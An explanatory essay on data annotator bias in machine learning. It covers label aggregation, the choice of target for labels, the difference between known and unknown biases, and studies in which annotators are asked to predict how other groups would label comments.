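# Known and unknown biases of data annotators: which ones a correction can anticipate, and what that means for claims of fairness

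## How labels are made and what counts as annotator bias

Data annotation means labelling examples so that a machine-learning model can learn from them. Annotators read comments, look at images or compare two chatbot answers, and record their judgements. Many are crowdworkers, who pick up short paid tasks through an online platform. Developers use annotators' judgements to train content filters, image classifiers and chatbots.

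Annotators differ from one another in lasting ways, and a model trained on their labels learns those differences. Researchers have documented some of them. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier experiments in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A project team that knows about such a difference can plan for it before labelling begins, but it can't plan for differences that come from traits nobody recorded or thought of. The term "annotator bias" covers both kinds, and it is hard to apply because labels can only be biased relative to what they should have been, which people disagree about.

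### From a comment to a model

Suppose a website wants a filter for offensive comments. It asks four annotators whether one user's reply to another, "Whatever you say, boss," is offensive. Anna marks it offensive, while Ben, Carla and David mark it not offensive.

These four are the annotator pool, the people who did the labelling. The target population is the group whose judgement the labels should represent, here perhaps everyone who uses the site. The two often differ. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) points out that American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, are whiter and younger than the country as a whole. Projects also often don't limit how many items one person may label, so a dataset can end up reflecting the opinions of its few busiest annotators.

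The site now has to merge the four labels, which researchers call aggregation. Under a majority vote, the comment becomes "not offensive" and Anna's label disappears. An average, counting offensive as 1 and not offensive as 0, gives 0.25. The site can also keep the labels as a distribution of 25% offensive and 75% not offensive. The average and the distribution carry the same information for a yes-or-no question, but not for a five-point scale, where two ratings of 1 and two of 5 have the same average as four ratings of 3.

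Whether the training target is the majority label or the distribution of annotators' labels affects the probabilities a model learns. A classifier outputs a probability for each possible label, and training adjusts it to reduce a number called the loss. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ *p* log *q*, summed over the labels, where *p* is the share that the training data give to a label and *q* is the probability that the model gives it. If 75% of annotators label a comment "not offensive" and the target is the majority label, a model that gives that label a probability of 75% has a loss of 0.29, and one that gives it 99% has a loss of 0.01, so training pushes the model towards certainty. If the target is the distribution, the same two models have losses of 0.56 and 1.16, and the loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the annotators' shares.

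Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, ran this comparison on three datasets, covering politeness, hard-to-classify photographs and whether one sentence follows from another. They kept the model design the same and changed only the target. Models that learned from distributions were, on average, 32% closer to the annotators' spread of answers. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence task, which had 100 labels per item, and did not change detectably on the other two. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) reports that a developer does not need to compute the shares. Training on the annotators' labels one at a time, with each item's proportions intact, led to the same result as training on the shares. The gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.019 with either method, compared with 0.082 for majority vote.

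When a project has several labels per item, discarding the minority labels seems unwise. But a model that reproduces a 25–75 split among four annotators reflects how those four people labeled the item, and four others might have split differently.

Chatbots learn from annotators slightly less directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators rank possible answers, and developers merge the rankings and use them to build a reward model, a program that scores any answer. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers. The same questions arise about who is in the annotator pool and how their judgments are merged.

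### Why the four labels differ

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four sources of variation in labels. The "boss" remark is one of the paper's examples, and invented biographies for the annotators show how all four sources can contribute to a single row of labels.

The comment could be a sneer or a joke between friends, and the annotators see its four words without the surrounding conversation. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur. Whether it is hate speech depends on who wrote it, so the text alone doesn't settle the question. More context would help in such cases, but more annotators would not.

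Like Anna, Carla thinks mockery is offensive, but she has a lasting tendency to take sarcasm literally. Other lasting tendencies can come from expertise, carelessness, ideology or strictness.

David usually hears sarcasm and shares Anna's standard, but this was his three-hundredth comment of the afternoon, and he slipped. Slips are common. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Slips may not cancel out, because they can tend in one direction. In a thesis on annotation, Beck found that annotators became slightly less likely to label a statement hateful or offensive as the task went on.

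Ben heard the sarcasm, but he thinks a jab at someone's bossiness is ordinary banter and would defend that view. Khurana and colleagues call an input like this polyphonic because it allows several valid perspectives. Their example is "I hate boomers", which everybody understands, though people differ over whether boomers can be a target of hate speech.

Three of the four annotators believe that mocking sarcasm is offensive, yet the majority vote was "not offensive", and no one could tell this from the labels alone. Asking again would catch David but not Carla, who would give the same answer, although someone else's written reason might make her reconsider. VariErr, the dataset that Chew and colleagues analyse, has roughly this design. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote down their reasons, then two months later judged all the labels and reasons without knowing whose they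 were. Annotators who rejected their own earlier reasoning had probably made a mistake, while those who stood by it had probably meant it. Few projects can afford this, and a cheaper option is a statistical model that estimates the different sources from many labels per person.

Carla's and Ben's labels are the ones that can add up to annotator bias, a systematic shift that comes from who the annotators are. A pool with many annotators like Carla or many like Ben will mark too few sarcastic comments as offensive, if there is a correct number to compare against. Ambiguity isn't a trait of the annotators, but it lets their leanings affect the labels more.

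### Biased against what?

*Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation* (Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm, 2024) defines bias as systematic differences between groups of annotators. This definition is practical because it needs no outside answer key, but it can't show which group is skewed, if either is. *Whose truth is it anyway?* (2025) warns that researchers often conflate disagreement with bias. Unbiased annotators can disagree over a hard item, and a pool of annotators can agree completely and still share a bias.

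Labels can be called shifted only in comparison with a target, meaning what they should have been. The three main candidates for this target are a single correct answer, the judgement of some population, and what the system's designers would have said.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, approaches the same choice by asking what role annotators play. On the *extension* model, annotators apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge, so the designers can freely overrule any judgment they think is wrong. On the *evidence* model, annotators tell the designers something they may not know, either about a fact (is this dosage correct?) or about a community's standards (would people here find this offensive?). On the *authority* model, a representative group of annotators decides how the system should behave, much like a small legislature, and its decision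 counts even if the designers disagree. The evidence model therefore covers two targets, a fact and a population's view, while the authority model gives the population the right to decide.

Developers have adopted different models, often without saying so. OpenAI's researchers did state theirs for InstructGPT, an early RLHF system: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". When they chose annotators, they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off. Anthropic's researchers, in work from the same year, mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne reads this approach as the evidence model.

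Suppose the website's labels follow the same pattern across a thousand sarcastic comments, with about a quarter of the pool marking each one offensive and the majority label always "not offensive". Suppose also that a proper survey of the site's users would find 60% of them offended by each comment. Measured against the users' views, the labels are badly biased, because the share marking each comment offensive is about 35 percentage points too low and the majority label is wrong every time. But if the site's written policy covers only threats and slurs, the designers would have marked every one of these comments "not offensive", and the majority labels have no bias measured against the designers' answers. A quality check using those answers would count Anna's label as an error, although most users would have given the same label.

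Coyne treats offensiveness as a matter of community standards, with no further fact behind them. Someone who thinks that harm is objective, and that the people on the receiving end see it best, would disagree and might therefore trust Anna over the other three. If the site instead asks whether the writer was being sarcastic, there is a single correct answer, which the writer knows, so everyone would count Carla's habit as an error.

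The target also settles how a project should recruit, check and merge. The table follows Coyne's recommendations.

| Target | Whom to recruit | Is agreement between annotators a sign of quality? | How to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | People with relevant knowledge | Yes | Majority vote is usually enough |
| A population's judgement | A representative sample, or people who know its views well | No, since the population itself may be divided | Keep the shares |
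| The designers' judgement | People who tend to judge as the designers do | Yes | Majority vote is usually enough |

(When annotators have authority, how to merge their votes becomes a question about fair procedure, and Coyne leaves it open.)

The case for majority vote on factual questions goes back to Condorcet. If each annotator is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. This improvement depends on the errors being independent, so if all eleven annotators miss sarcasm, their majority vote is no better at detecting it than one annotator's label.

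Röttger and colleagues tested how much annotators' instructions affect their labels. They split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and on average two annotators agreed on 73.9% of posts. The second group applied detailed guidelines, and agreement rose to 93.7%. The third group got the same question as the second but only a short definition of hate speech, and agreed 72.5% of the time, no better than the first group. Annotators given only a short definition apparently fall back on their own views. The 93.7% agreement shows that annotators applied one standard consistently, but it doesn't show that their labels had little bias, because that standard could be far from what any population thinks.

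Many projects never choose a target for their labels. Annotators for InstructGPT had instructions to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that an annotator could take this to mean applying company policy, personal opinion or community standards. If different annotators take it differently, the dataset mixes several targets, and nobody can say which one to measure the labels' bias against.

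### Error to remove or information to keep

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes the field's traditional assumption that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is noise for aggregation to remove. On this view, systematic differences between annotators are measurement errors. That is clearly right in some cases. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) deals with annotators who confirm or reject a proposed label for an object in an image. They tend to accept whatever is proposed, a habit nobody would want to preserve as a point of view. The researchers built a second version of the task that weakens this habit by shuffling objects of all classes, and they measured the bias by comparing the two sets of answers. They also corrected the labels by subtracting an allowance for the habit from the acceptance rate. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels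 using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) takes the same view of social bias, treating annotators as imperfect sources whose biases can make a model unfair.

Perspectivists reject the single-truth assumption and hold that datasets should preserve divergent opinions, as Cabitza, Campagner and Basile argue in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2023). Weak perspectivism takes the differences into account during annotation, perhaps by giving annotators unequal weight, but still ends with one label. Strong perspectivism carries the differences through to the model's output. Munir, Mah and colleagues make the case more combatively in *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of 346 papers. They call the single-truth assumption a fallacy and say that it erases the experience of people outside the majority.

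Fleisig and colleagues make what seems to be the better argument for perspectivism by distinguishing two meanings of "bias". In statistics, if the group's average is taken as the truth, an annotator whose labels are far from it is biased. In ordinary speech, bias means prejudice. An annotator can be biased in the statistical sense without being prejudiced. Someone from the community that a comment insults may know things about the comment that the other annotators don't. In that case the average label is the prejudiced one, and a filter that drops outliers will drop the annotator who knew more.

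Fleisig and colleagues concede that a perspectivist project that keeps all disagreement also keeps the junk from spammers and inattentive annotators. They suggest screening annotators with control items so clear that nobody could reasonably disagree, or checking each annotator's labels for consistency. Misreadings are harder to screen out. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), on a task where annotators judge how two pieces of text relate, notes that variation comes from misinterpretation as well as valid differences of perspective. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), itself a perspectivist paper, separates disagreement that better task design can reduce from disagreement rooted in the annotators' identities.

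Much of this dispute is resolved once a project states what its labels are for. Systematic disagreement is error if the labels are meant to record a fact or apply a policy, but it is information to keep if they are meant to represent a population. A problem remains even then, because Carla and Ben gave the same label to the same comment, and only Ben's is an opinion worth keeping. Keeping every label also doesn't change who was in the annotator pool. If 60% of the site's users would take offence at a comment but only 25% of the annotators did, an accurate record of the labels still misrepresents the users.

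## The difference between a known unknown and an unknown unknown

Researchers use the terms "known unknown" and "unknown unknown" to separate the annotator biases that a team can plan for from those it can't. Donald Rumsfeld, then the American defence secretary, made the terms famous at a Pentagon press briefing in February 2002, when a reporter asked whether there was evidence that Iraq would supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. According to the transcript in CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), he replied that there are "known unknowns", things we know we don't know, and also "unknown unknowns; the ones we don't know we don't know".

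American defence engineers had used both terms since the 1960s. In his 2011 memoir, *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld recalls hearing a variant from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when they served together on a commission about missile threats. Some intelligence briefers had treated a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it wasn't happening. Dataset builders can make the same mistake by concluding that their labels are unbiased when they never checked the trait that causes a bias.

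The terms reached annotation through research on chatbots. In the 2023 working paper *Can Generative AI Improve Social Science Research?*, Bail asked whether language models could stand in for people in surveys and experiments. He cites a comparison with 60 American demographic groups, in which models were especially poor at reproducing the survey answers of people over 65 and people who live alone. Researchers can partly correct such a skew by telling the model to answer as a member of a particular group, but somebody has to notice it first. Bail argues that researchers can examine only "known unknowns" as long as companies keep their training data secret. Researchers might not think to check how a model portrays isolated elderly people if those people have no way to complain about it.

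Jakobsen and colleagues cite Bail and apply the distinction to annotators. Their correction is to ask annotators how other people would label an item. They write that this may reduce an already documented bias in advance, but that it "is not suitable to reduce annotation bias due to unknown annotator characteristics". This is because someone has to tell the annotators who the "other people" are. The researchers could describe them as half Democrats and half Republicans only because they had already decided that party was the trait that mattered.

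### What each term covers

A documented bias, or known unknown, has a source that someone has already named, but its size in the new dataset is not yet known. An unnamed bias, or unknown unknown, comes from a trait that nobody has recorded or suspected. Either kind can be small or large, so an unnamed bias may be larger than everything the team planned for.

For a correction made in advance, a bias is an unknown unknown if the people planning the dataset didn't know about the trait behind it and couldn't have read about it. The test can't be whether anyone at all suspected the trait, because somebody has probably suspected almost any trait of almost anything. What planners can know changes over time. *MOS-Bias* (2026), on ratings of how good recorded speech sounds, points out that researchers had long documented the influence of annotators' gender on text and image labels but had overlooked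 it in speech ratings. Once somebody publishes such a finding, later teams can plan for it, but the old ratings remain as biased as before.

A team can also know that something is wrong without knowing what. Suppose two batches of annotators, recruited a month apart, label the same comments. One batch marks 20% of them offensive, the other marks 30%, and nothing in the records explains the gap. Rumsfeld would presumably call this a known unknown, since the team knows it is missing something. For correction, it still belongs with the unnamed biases, because the team has no trait to balance the pool on or to mention in a question.

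To measure how a trait affects the labels, the team must have named the trait and recorded it for each annotator, and the annotators must differ on it. These three conditions give six main cases, shown here for projects that label comments or arguments.

| Has anyone named the trait? | Did the project record it? | Does the pool vary on it? | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Party, in a mixed pool | Documented; the team can measure it |
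| Yes | Yes | No | Party, in a pool of Democrats only | Documented; the team needs outside data to measure it |
| Yes | No | Perhaps | Political views, when nobody asked about them | Documented; the team can't measure it |
| No | Yes | Yes | Browser language, which the platform happened to log | Nobody planned for it, but an analyst could find it |
| No | No | Yes | Having once moderated a forum | Unnamed; it looks like unexplained disagreement |
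| No | No | No | Years of exposure to online insults, in everyone | Unnamed; it causes no disagreement at all |

If the pool contains only Democrats, the team knows every annotator's party but has no Republican labels for comparison. It can recruit some Republicans or borrow an estimate from another dataset, which may not apply. Many projects are in the row below, where someone has named the trait but nobody asked the annotators about it. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of datasets in which people judge how good an argument is, found that projects rarely collected annotators' political views, an obvious source of bias for that task. A quarter of the datasets used students as annotators, and only five had annotators chosen to meet some standard of social or political balance.

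The examples of unnamed biases are slightly misleading, because giving an example names the trait. They are unnamed only for a team that hasn't thought of them.

Any trait sorts annotators into groups, even one nobody has thought of, so a team could look for unknown biases by trying every possible grouping. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, tried this on datasets about toxicity and hate speech. They looked for groups whose ratings clustered around one value even when the whole pool's ratings had split into separate camps. Such a group could reflect something nobody records, such as annotators being less strict after lunch, which is their example. In two datasets with about five annotators per comment, some comments had no such group, even though they checked every combination of three or more people. They suspect that the group that would explain the split was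 missing from the pool.

That may be so, but small numbers could produce the same result. If five people give ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, any three of those ratings leave a gap on the scale. In the datasets with at least 70 annotators per comment, the researchers always found a group that fitted. This isn't surprising either, because among 70 people choosing from five options, at least 14 must give the same answer. Finding that 14 people agree also doesn't identify the trait they have in common.

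### Where the line is hard to draw

A team labelling sexist tweets might expect men and women to differ, because gender has mattered in other labelling tasks. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found no significant effect of gender on such labels, but it did find a significant effect of ethnicity. Compared with white annotators, the odds of labelling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators and 0.46 times as high for Latino annotators. If a white annotator had a 50% chance of labelling a tweet sexist, these ratios would give a Black annotator an 85% chance and a Latino annotator a 32% chance.

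Gender was a known unknown here, with an effect too small to detect. When a team assumes that a bias carries over from another task, that bias is a known unknown because the team has named its source, even if its size turns out to be zero. But the assumption covers only the trait it mentions. If a team had thought about gender but never about ethnicity, the larger bias, from ethnicity, would have been an unknown unknown.

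Even a bias documented in the same dataset may not show up clearly in a reanalysis. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed four collections of harmful language, including Reddit comments that annotators had rated for offensiveness. An earlier analysis of those comments had found differences between demographic groups. When Maurer and colleagues allowed each annotator a personal level of strictness, no trait had a clear effect on its own any more. They think this allowance may explain the different result. Effects also varied considerably between datasets, so they urge caution about applying findings from one dataset to another.

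They did find annotator traits that matter only for certain Reddit comments. Hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. The difference between men's and women's ratings depended on how many people a comment mentioned by name. In a pilot study, Jakobsen and colleagues similarly found a bias in Democrats' and Republicans' labels on only six of 14 texts, although all 14 were about controversial topics.

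A bias like this is documented if somebody has named both the trait and the kind of item. If somebody has named only the trait, the team may well record age, compare the average ratings of older and younger annotators, see little difference and stop. The bias then resembles the one from the logged browser language, because nobody planned for it, but the team has the records needed to find it. We can't expect teams to foresee every such combination. Maurer and colleagues screened up to 5,264 possible effects in a single model, using a method that pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero. For the Reddit comments, only seven remained.

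Sometimes a team knows that a trait matters but can't predict which way it will push the labels. Maurer and colleagues cite an experiment in which more conservative annotators rated anti-Black posts as less toxic than other annotators did, and posts in African American English as more toxic. If each difference were half a point on a five-point scale, and a dataset had equal numbers of both kinds of post, conservatives and others would have the same average rating, but the ratings of both kinds would still be skewed. This is a documented bias because the team can name its source. Without knowing the direction, the team can still balance its pool on politics, but it can't subtract a fixed amount from the ratings.

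Poor proxies are harder to classify. A team may use party affiliation as a proxy for opinions because it is easy to ask about. Jakobsen and colleagues treat party as a demographic trait but acknowledge that it is closely tied to opinion. Fleisig and colleagues separate opinions from demographics, and suggest that opinions and media habits may matter more than demographics on some tasks. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) likewise cites evidence that attitudes directly related to the task have more influence.

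Political party can be a poor proxy for the opinions that affect how annotators label comments. Suppose that annotators who regard insults as a normal part of online life mark 20% of comments offensive, and everyone else marks 60%. Among the public, 30% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans hold this tolerant view. Democrats would then mark 48% of comments offensive on average and Republicans 32%, a gap of 16 points, while the gap between tolerant annotators and everyone else is 40 points. Now suppose crowdworkers are more tolerant than the public, with 50% of the Democrats and 90% of the Republicans holding the tolerant view. A pool split evenly between the parties would mark 32% of comments offensive, compared with 40% for an evenly split public. The gap between the parties would still be 16 points, so a team that checked only party would not notice that its annotators were more tolerant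 than the public.

Those eight missing points are a known unknown if the team used party as a rough substitute for tolerance of insults, because it then knew which trait it had failed to record. If the team believed that party itself was the cause, the bias is an unknown unknown.

Annotators may also misreport a trait. Jakobsen and colleagues recruited Democrats and Republicans through separate links, then asked everyone for their party again. In each experiment, they excluded the roughly 6% of participants whose answers didn't match (80 people in one and 22 in the other). Some may have lied, and others may have changed their minds since filling in their profiles.

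Suppose nobody had checked, and 6% of the annotators in each of two equally large groups were recorded under the wrong party. A true gap of 20 points between the parties would then look like 17.6, since each group's average would include some people from the other party. The bias would still be documented, but underestimated. But if the people who misreport their party also label differently, perhaps because they hide opinions that they expect others to dislike, their reticence is a separate trait, and probably one that few teams would think of. Dropping these annotators makes the comparison between parties cleaner, but it also removes the labels that could show an effect of reticence.

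### The other meaning in machine learning

In much of machine learning, "unknown unknowns" refers to a model's mistakes rather than to annotators' traits. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost open *Beat the Machine* (2011) with Rumsfeld's words, then use "known unknown" for an item on which the model has low confidence and "unknown unknown" for one it gets wrong with high confidence. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* used the term in the same way a decade later.

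Confident errors are hard to find by sampling. Attenberg and colleagues give the example of a filter for hate speech on web pages that is right 95% of the time. Less than 0.1% of pages contain hate speech, so someone would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one that the filter had missed. The researchers instead paid crowdworkers to look for the filter's mistakes, with a bonus of up to 50 cents that rose with the filter's confidence. Errors made up 27% of the pages the workers submitted, compared with 9% of a sample spread across all levels of confidence. Across the researchers' two filters, the model had been completely certain in a quarter of the errors the workers found.

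Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used an algorithm to look for such errors in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. In their example, a model trained only on black dogs and white or brown cats can learn to tell them apart by colour alone, and will then confidently label a white dog as a cat. Because errors of this kind tend to cluster, the algorithm sorts items into similar groups, requests the correct label for a few items from each, and then requests more labels from groups where it has found mistakes. This method depends on the available data describing the items well enough to separate the groups. Otherwise, the researchers write, no algorithm would do better than searching blindly.

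The two meanings can apply to the same comment. A filter trained on majority labels might assign a 99% probability to "Whatever you say, boss" being inoffensive when most of the site's users find it offensive. If we take the users' judgment as correct, this error is an unknown unknown in the machine-learning sense, whether or not the team knew about the annotator trait that skewed the labels. An annotator bias that nobody has identified may also lead to low-confidence predictions, and errors among those are known unknowns in the machine-learning sense.

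Methods for finding confident errors also need a judge who knows the right answer. Attenberg and colleagues used trusted human judges and assumed that nobody would dispute the truth once it was known. That assumption is reasonable for telling cats from dogs, but people who judge offensive comments are annotators too. If they miss sarcasm as often as the people who labelled the training data, they will agree with the filter about the "boss" comment, and nobody will count the filter's decision as an error.

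## Asking annotators how other people would answer

Jakobsen and colleagues ask annotators how other people would label an item, an approach called belief elicitation. A team using it has to add the question to the task before labelling begins, either alongside the request for annotators' own judgements or in place of it. A Democrat and a Republican may disagree about a statement but agree about how a mixed group would judge it. If so, labels based on their beliefs about the group would be less partisan than labels based on their own opinions. The researchers tested this in two experiments with 1,590 Democrats and Republicans.

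### The question and the bonus

Participants read a statement and rated whether it was an argument on a scale from 0 to 1. They then gave a range for what they thought the average answer would be in a group that was half Democrat and half Republican. Someone might rate a statement 0.9 and expect the group's average to be between 0.4 and 0.6. The midpoint of that range, 0.5, could then replace 0.9 as the label.

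The researchers also tried paying a bonus for good intervals. The score was *S* = 1 − *W* if the interval contained the group's true average and 0 if it didn't, where *W* is the width of the interval. (The general rule raises 1 − *W* to a power *g*, which equals 1 at the researchers' setting of λ = 0.5.) A narrower interval scores higher if it contains the average, but is less likely to contain it. Suppose a participant thinks an interval 0.2 wide has a 50% chance of containing the average, one 0.4 wide has an 80% chance, and one 0.6 wide has a 95% chance. The expected scores are 0.40, 0.48 and 0.38, so the participant does best with the interval 0.4 wide. Someone more certain of the answer would do better with a narrower one.

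The bonuses made no notable difference, which fits other research on paying people for accurate beliefs. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviewed more than 25 payment schemes for answers that nobody can check, and found little good evidence that they work, mainly because respondents don't understand how their answers turn into money. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared complex payment schemes with simply asking people online, and *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* (190researchblog) reports that the theoretical advantages of the complex schemes did not always produce better data. These findings are convenient for labelling teams, because a team can pay the bonus only if it knows the mixed group's true average, and a team that already had labels from a balanced group would have less need to ask about beliefs.

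Paying annotators to agree with each other is riskier. Lehmann gives the example of someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph but is paid only if another person writes the same label, so it is safer to write "lynx". Annotators who are rewarded for agreement are therefore implicitly being asked what they think the majority would answer, and their own judgements are lost.

### How far the parties moved together

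The first experiment had 1,260 participants, and its statements included Democratic arguments and Republican arguments. When participants gave their own judgements, the parties' medians were 0.15 apart for one kind of argument and 0.14 apart for the other. When they reported their beliefs about the mixed group, the gaps shrank to 0.02 and 0.01. In the second experiment, which had 330 participants, the gaps fell from 0.05 and 0.10 to 0.01 for both kinds.

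Jakobsen and colleagues define bias as a systematic difference between groups of annotators, and asking annotators how other people would answer removed nearly all of it. But the labels were supposed to represent a population that was half Democrat and half Republican, and annotators from the two parties can agree on a number that is wrong for that population.

This happened with the Democratic arguments, where the average judgement was about 0.67 but participants expected, on average, about 0.57. For the Republican arguments, their beliefs were close to the true average of 0.50.

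The study's explanation is that people exaggerate the other side's views. Suppose Democrats rate a statement 0.74 on average and Republicans rate it 0.60, so the true average for the mixed group is 0.67. If Democrats know their own party's average but imagine that Republicans would say 0.40, they will predict 0.57. Republicans will also predict 0.57 if they know their own average but imagine that Democrats would say 0.54. There is then no gap between the parties' predictions, but the label is 0.10 too low.

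An error of 0.10 is large compared with the bias the question was meant to remove. If the parties' averages differ by about as much as their medians, an all-Democrat pool would miss the target by half the gap, or about 0.07. So for the Democratic arguments, a large pool drawn entirely from one party would probably come closer to the truth by giving its own opinions than by predicting everyone's. For the Republican arguments, its predictions would be much closer than its opinions.

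Pool size matters because individual judgements vary a lot. Jakobsen and colleagues used a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing small samples from the data and checking each result. With fewer than 19 annotators per item, the average belief was closer to the population's average judgement than the sample's average judgement was. With a one-sided pool, beliefs stayed closer up to about 40 annotators. The researchers also report that beliefs were "not always closer to the population average", so these thresholds don't hold for every statement.

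Averaging annotators' beliefs about how other people would answer is more accurate than averaging their own judgements only when the number of annotators is below a threshold. If *n* annotators from a balanced pool give their own judgements, the expected squared error of the average is σ_J²/*n*, where σ_J is the standard deviation of individual judgements. This error shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If they give beliefs instead, it is *b*² + σ_B²/*n*, where σ_B is the standard deviation of beliefs and *b* is the average error in beliefs, which more annotators can't reduce. Beliefs are better as long as *n* is below (σ_J² − σ_B²)/*b*². With made-up standard deviations of 0.35 for judgements and 0.15 for beliefs, the threshold is 10 annotators if beliefs are off by 0.10 on average, and 40 if they are off by 0.05.

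Many projects collect about five labels per item, well below 19. For them, the belief question seems worth using, although much of its advantage comes from answers that vary less rather than from correcting a bias.

### Exaggeration or a pull towards the middle

Another possible reason why beliefs averaged 0.57 instead of 0.67 is that people who are unsure of a number drift towards what looks like a neutral answer, presumably 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This would explain the shortfall for the Democratic arguments. It would also make beliefs about the Republican arguments look accurate, because their true average happened to be 0.50.

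Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, found this kind of drift in probability estimates. In one experiment, people estimated their chance of ranking first in a random group of four. Those who divided the probability between "first" and "not first" said 38% on average, while those who divided it among all four ranks said 22%. The change in wording told them nothing about their ability, but it lowered the even split from 50% to 25%. Both groups had the same financial incentives for accuracy, which did not prevent the effect. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, also confirmed a bias towards the centre in data from an earlier laboratory study of a popular payment rule.

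Zihlmann models a reported belief as (1 − α)θ + α*d*, where θ is what the person really thinks, *d* is the neutral answer and α is the weight on it. Researchers can estimate α and remove the pull toward *d* by asking the question in two wordings that have different neutral answers. In the ranking experiment, the reports differed by 16 points and the neutral answers by 25, so α is about 0.64. Solving for θ gives about 17% with either wording. After this correction, people who had looked overconfident turned out to be underconfident.

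If the same thing happened to Jakobsen and colleagues' participants, and they had the true average of 0.67 in mind, reporting 0.57 implies that they gave the middle of the scale a weight of about 0.59. If they had only pulled their own judgements towards the middle with that weight, the gap of 0.15 between the parties would have shrunk to about 0.06, but the gap actually shrank to 0.02. So the drift probably doesn't explain the whole result, and participants do seem to have set aside some of their own view.

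Statements with no political content would help to separate the two explanations. If both parties rate a statement at 0.9, there is no real difference to exaggerate, so beliefs about each party's rating should also be near 0.9 if exaggeration is the cause. If beliefs are instead pulled toward the middle of the scale with a weight of 0.59, they should be about 0.66.

### What the team had to know beforehand

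The researchers had to know that party mattered, and they also had to decide on the population's party makeup. A group that is half Democrat and half Republican is simple to describe, but it leaves out independents. A real website's users might be 70% Democrats, and annotators would then have to estimate each party's answer and weight the two correctly in their heads. It would be easier for annotators to answer for each party separately and for the researchers to combine the answers.

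The researchers also knew where to find the bias, because they had used their pilot study to choose statements on which the parties differed. A team labelling 100,000 comments doesn't know in advance which comments will divide the parties. If it asks annotators to predict other people's answers for every comment, it will replace sound judgements with predictions on the comments where party makes no difference. If those predictions are exaggerated or drift towards the middle, they could add error where there was no partisan bias to remove.

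Replacing annotators' judgements with their beliefs about how other people would answer can also hide disagreement. Annotators' predictions of an average can agree closely even when the population is sharply divided, so a model trained only on those predictions wouldn't learn about the division. Annotators in the experiments gave their own judgement before their belief, and it seems wise to collect and keep both.

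### Predicting a named group

In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) collected annotations for 2,310 comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Each annotator rated how offensive a comment was, then predicted how offensive people of the other political identities would find it, with independents counted as a third identity. The researchers call this predicted offence "vicarious offence", and they could check the predictions against each group's own ratings.

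Republicans were the worst at predicting the other groups, and the other groups were also bad at predicting Republicans. Yet the two groups of predictors that agreed most were Democrats and independents, when predicting what would offend Republicans. On comments about abortion, Republicans and independents also agreed about what would offend Democrats, and again they predicted poorly. A team that had recruited only Democrats and independents would see consistent predictions and have no reason to doubt them. This result, from a different task with many more items, supports the same worry about the argument experiments, that agreement among people predicting a group is weak evidence that they are right.

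Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) analysed these comments further in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*. They define a vicarious annotation for a group as a table of answers to "how would a member of that group label this?", with one row per item and one column per annotator outside the group. On every measure used, Republicans agreed with one another more when predicting the labels of either of the other groups than when giving their own.

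A team might be able to recruit fewer people from a hard-to-reach group by asking others to predict that group's answers. Pandita and colleagues note that this assumes the predictors can be trusted to represent the group. If they can't, the team has to find better predictors or recruit from every group. The team can check this only by collecting some labels from the group itself. Asking for predictions may still be worthwhile, since a team could use a few hundred labels from Republicans to check whether predictions of Republicans' answers on many thousands of other comments are usable.

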